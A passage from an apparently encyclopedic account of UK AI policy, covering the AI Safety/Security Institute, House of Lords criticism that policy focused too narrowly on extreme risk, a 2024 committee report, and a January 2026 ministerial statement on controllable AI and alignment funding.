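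The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government gave it the aim of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. This resembles the 2021 promise to monitor AI progress more precisely, though there is no evidence that its founders were trying to keep that promise. It is equally unclear whether the summit drew on an earlier proposal by the Lords AI committee, which had called for a global summit in London by the end of 2019, but on the ethical use of AI.

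### Complaints that Britain leaned too far towards extreme risk

Hall called the change of direction the "March pivot". She told the House of Lords that work on security risks was good but had become a "tunnel", and that skills, education and industry's use of AI were suffering. She thought regulating facial recognition was more important. Jeremy Silver, who ran a government-backed technology centre, said officials had left other work to prepare for the summit. Hall had helped to write the older strategy and had lost her role, so she was not a neutral observer. But she and Silver both said that some earlier programmes, such as research funding, had continued.

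Lord Lipsey, a member of the committee, asked whether telling regulators not to focus on hypothetical risks meant avoiding the question of unlikely but enormous disasters. Hall assured him that AI would not massacre humanity "in our lifetimes".

In its 2024 report, the committee mostly agreed with Hall. According to a summary by SCL, a society for technology law, the committee found that policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and that fears about humanity's survival were exaggerated. It wanted more attention to economic opportunities and to nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation. It also warned that large companies might gain too much influence over the rules. But it accepted that nobody could rule out catastrophic risks, and it called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk models.

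Ministers were unwilling to go as far as that last recommendation. Silver's account gives some support to Kate Crawford's 2016 warning about distraction, but British law gave hardly any priority to extreme risk. Britain's institute depended on companies for access to their models, and the government had no power to stop a release.

On 29 January 2026 Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, told peers in a debate on superintelligence that AI must remain "secure and controllable", according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). She pointed to the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 models, and to a £15 million fund for alignment research. She would not say whether the government planned further legislation.
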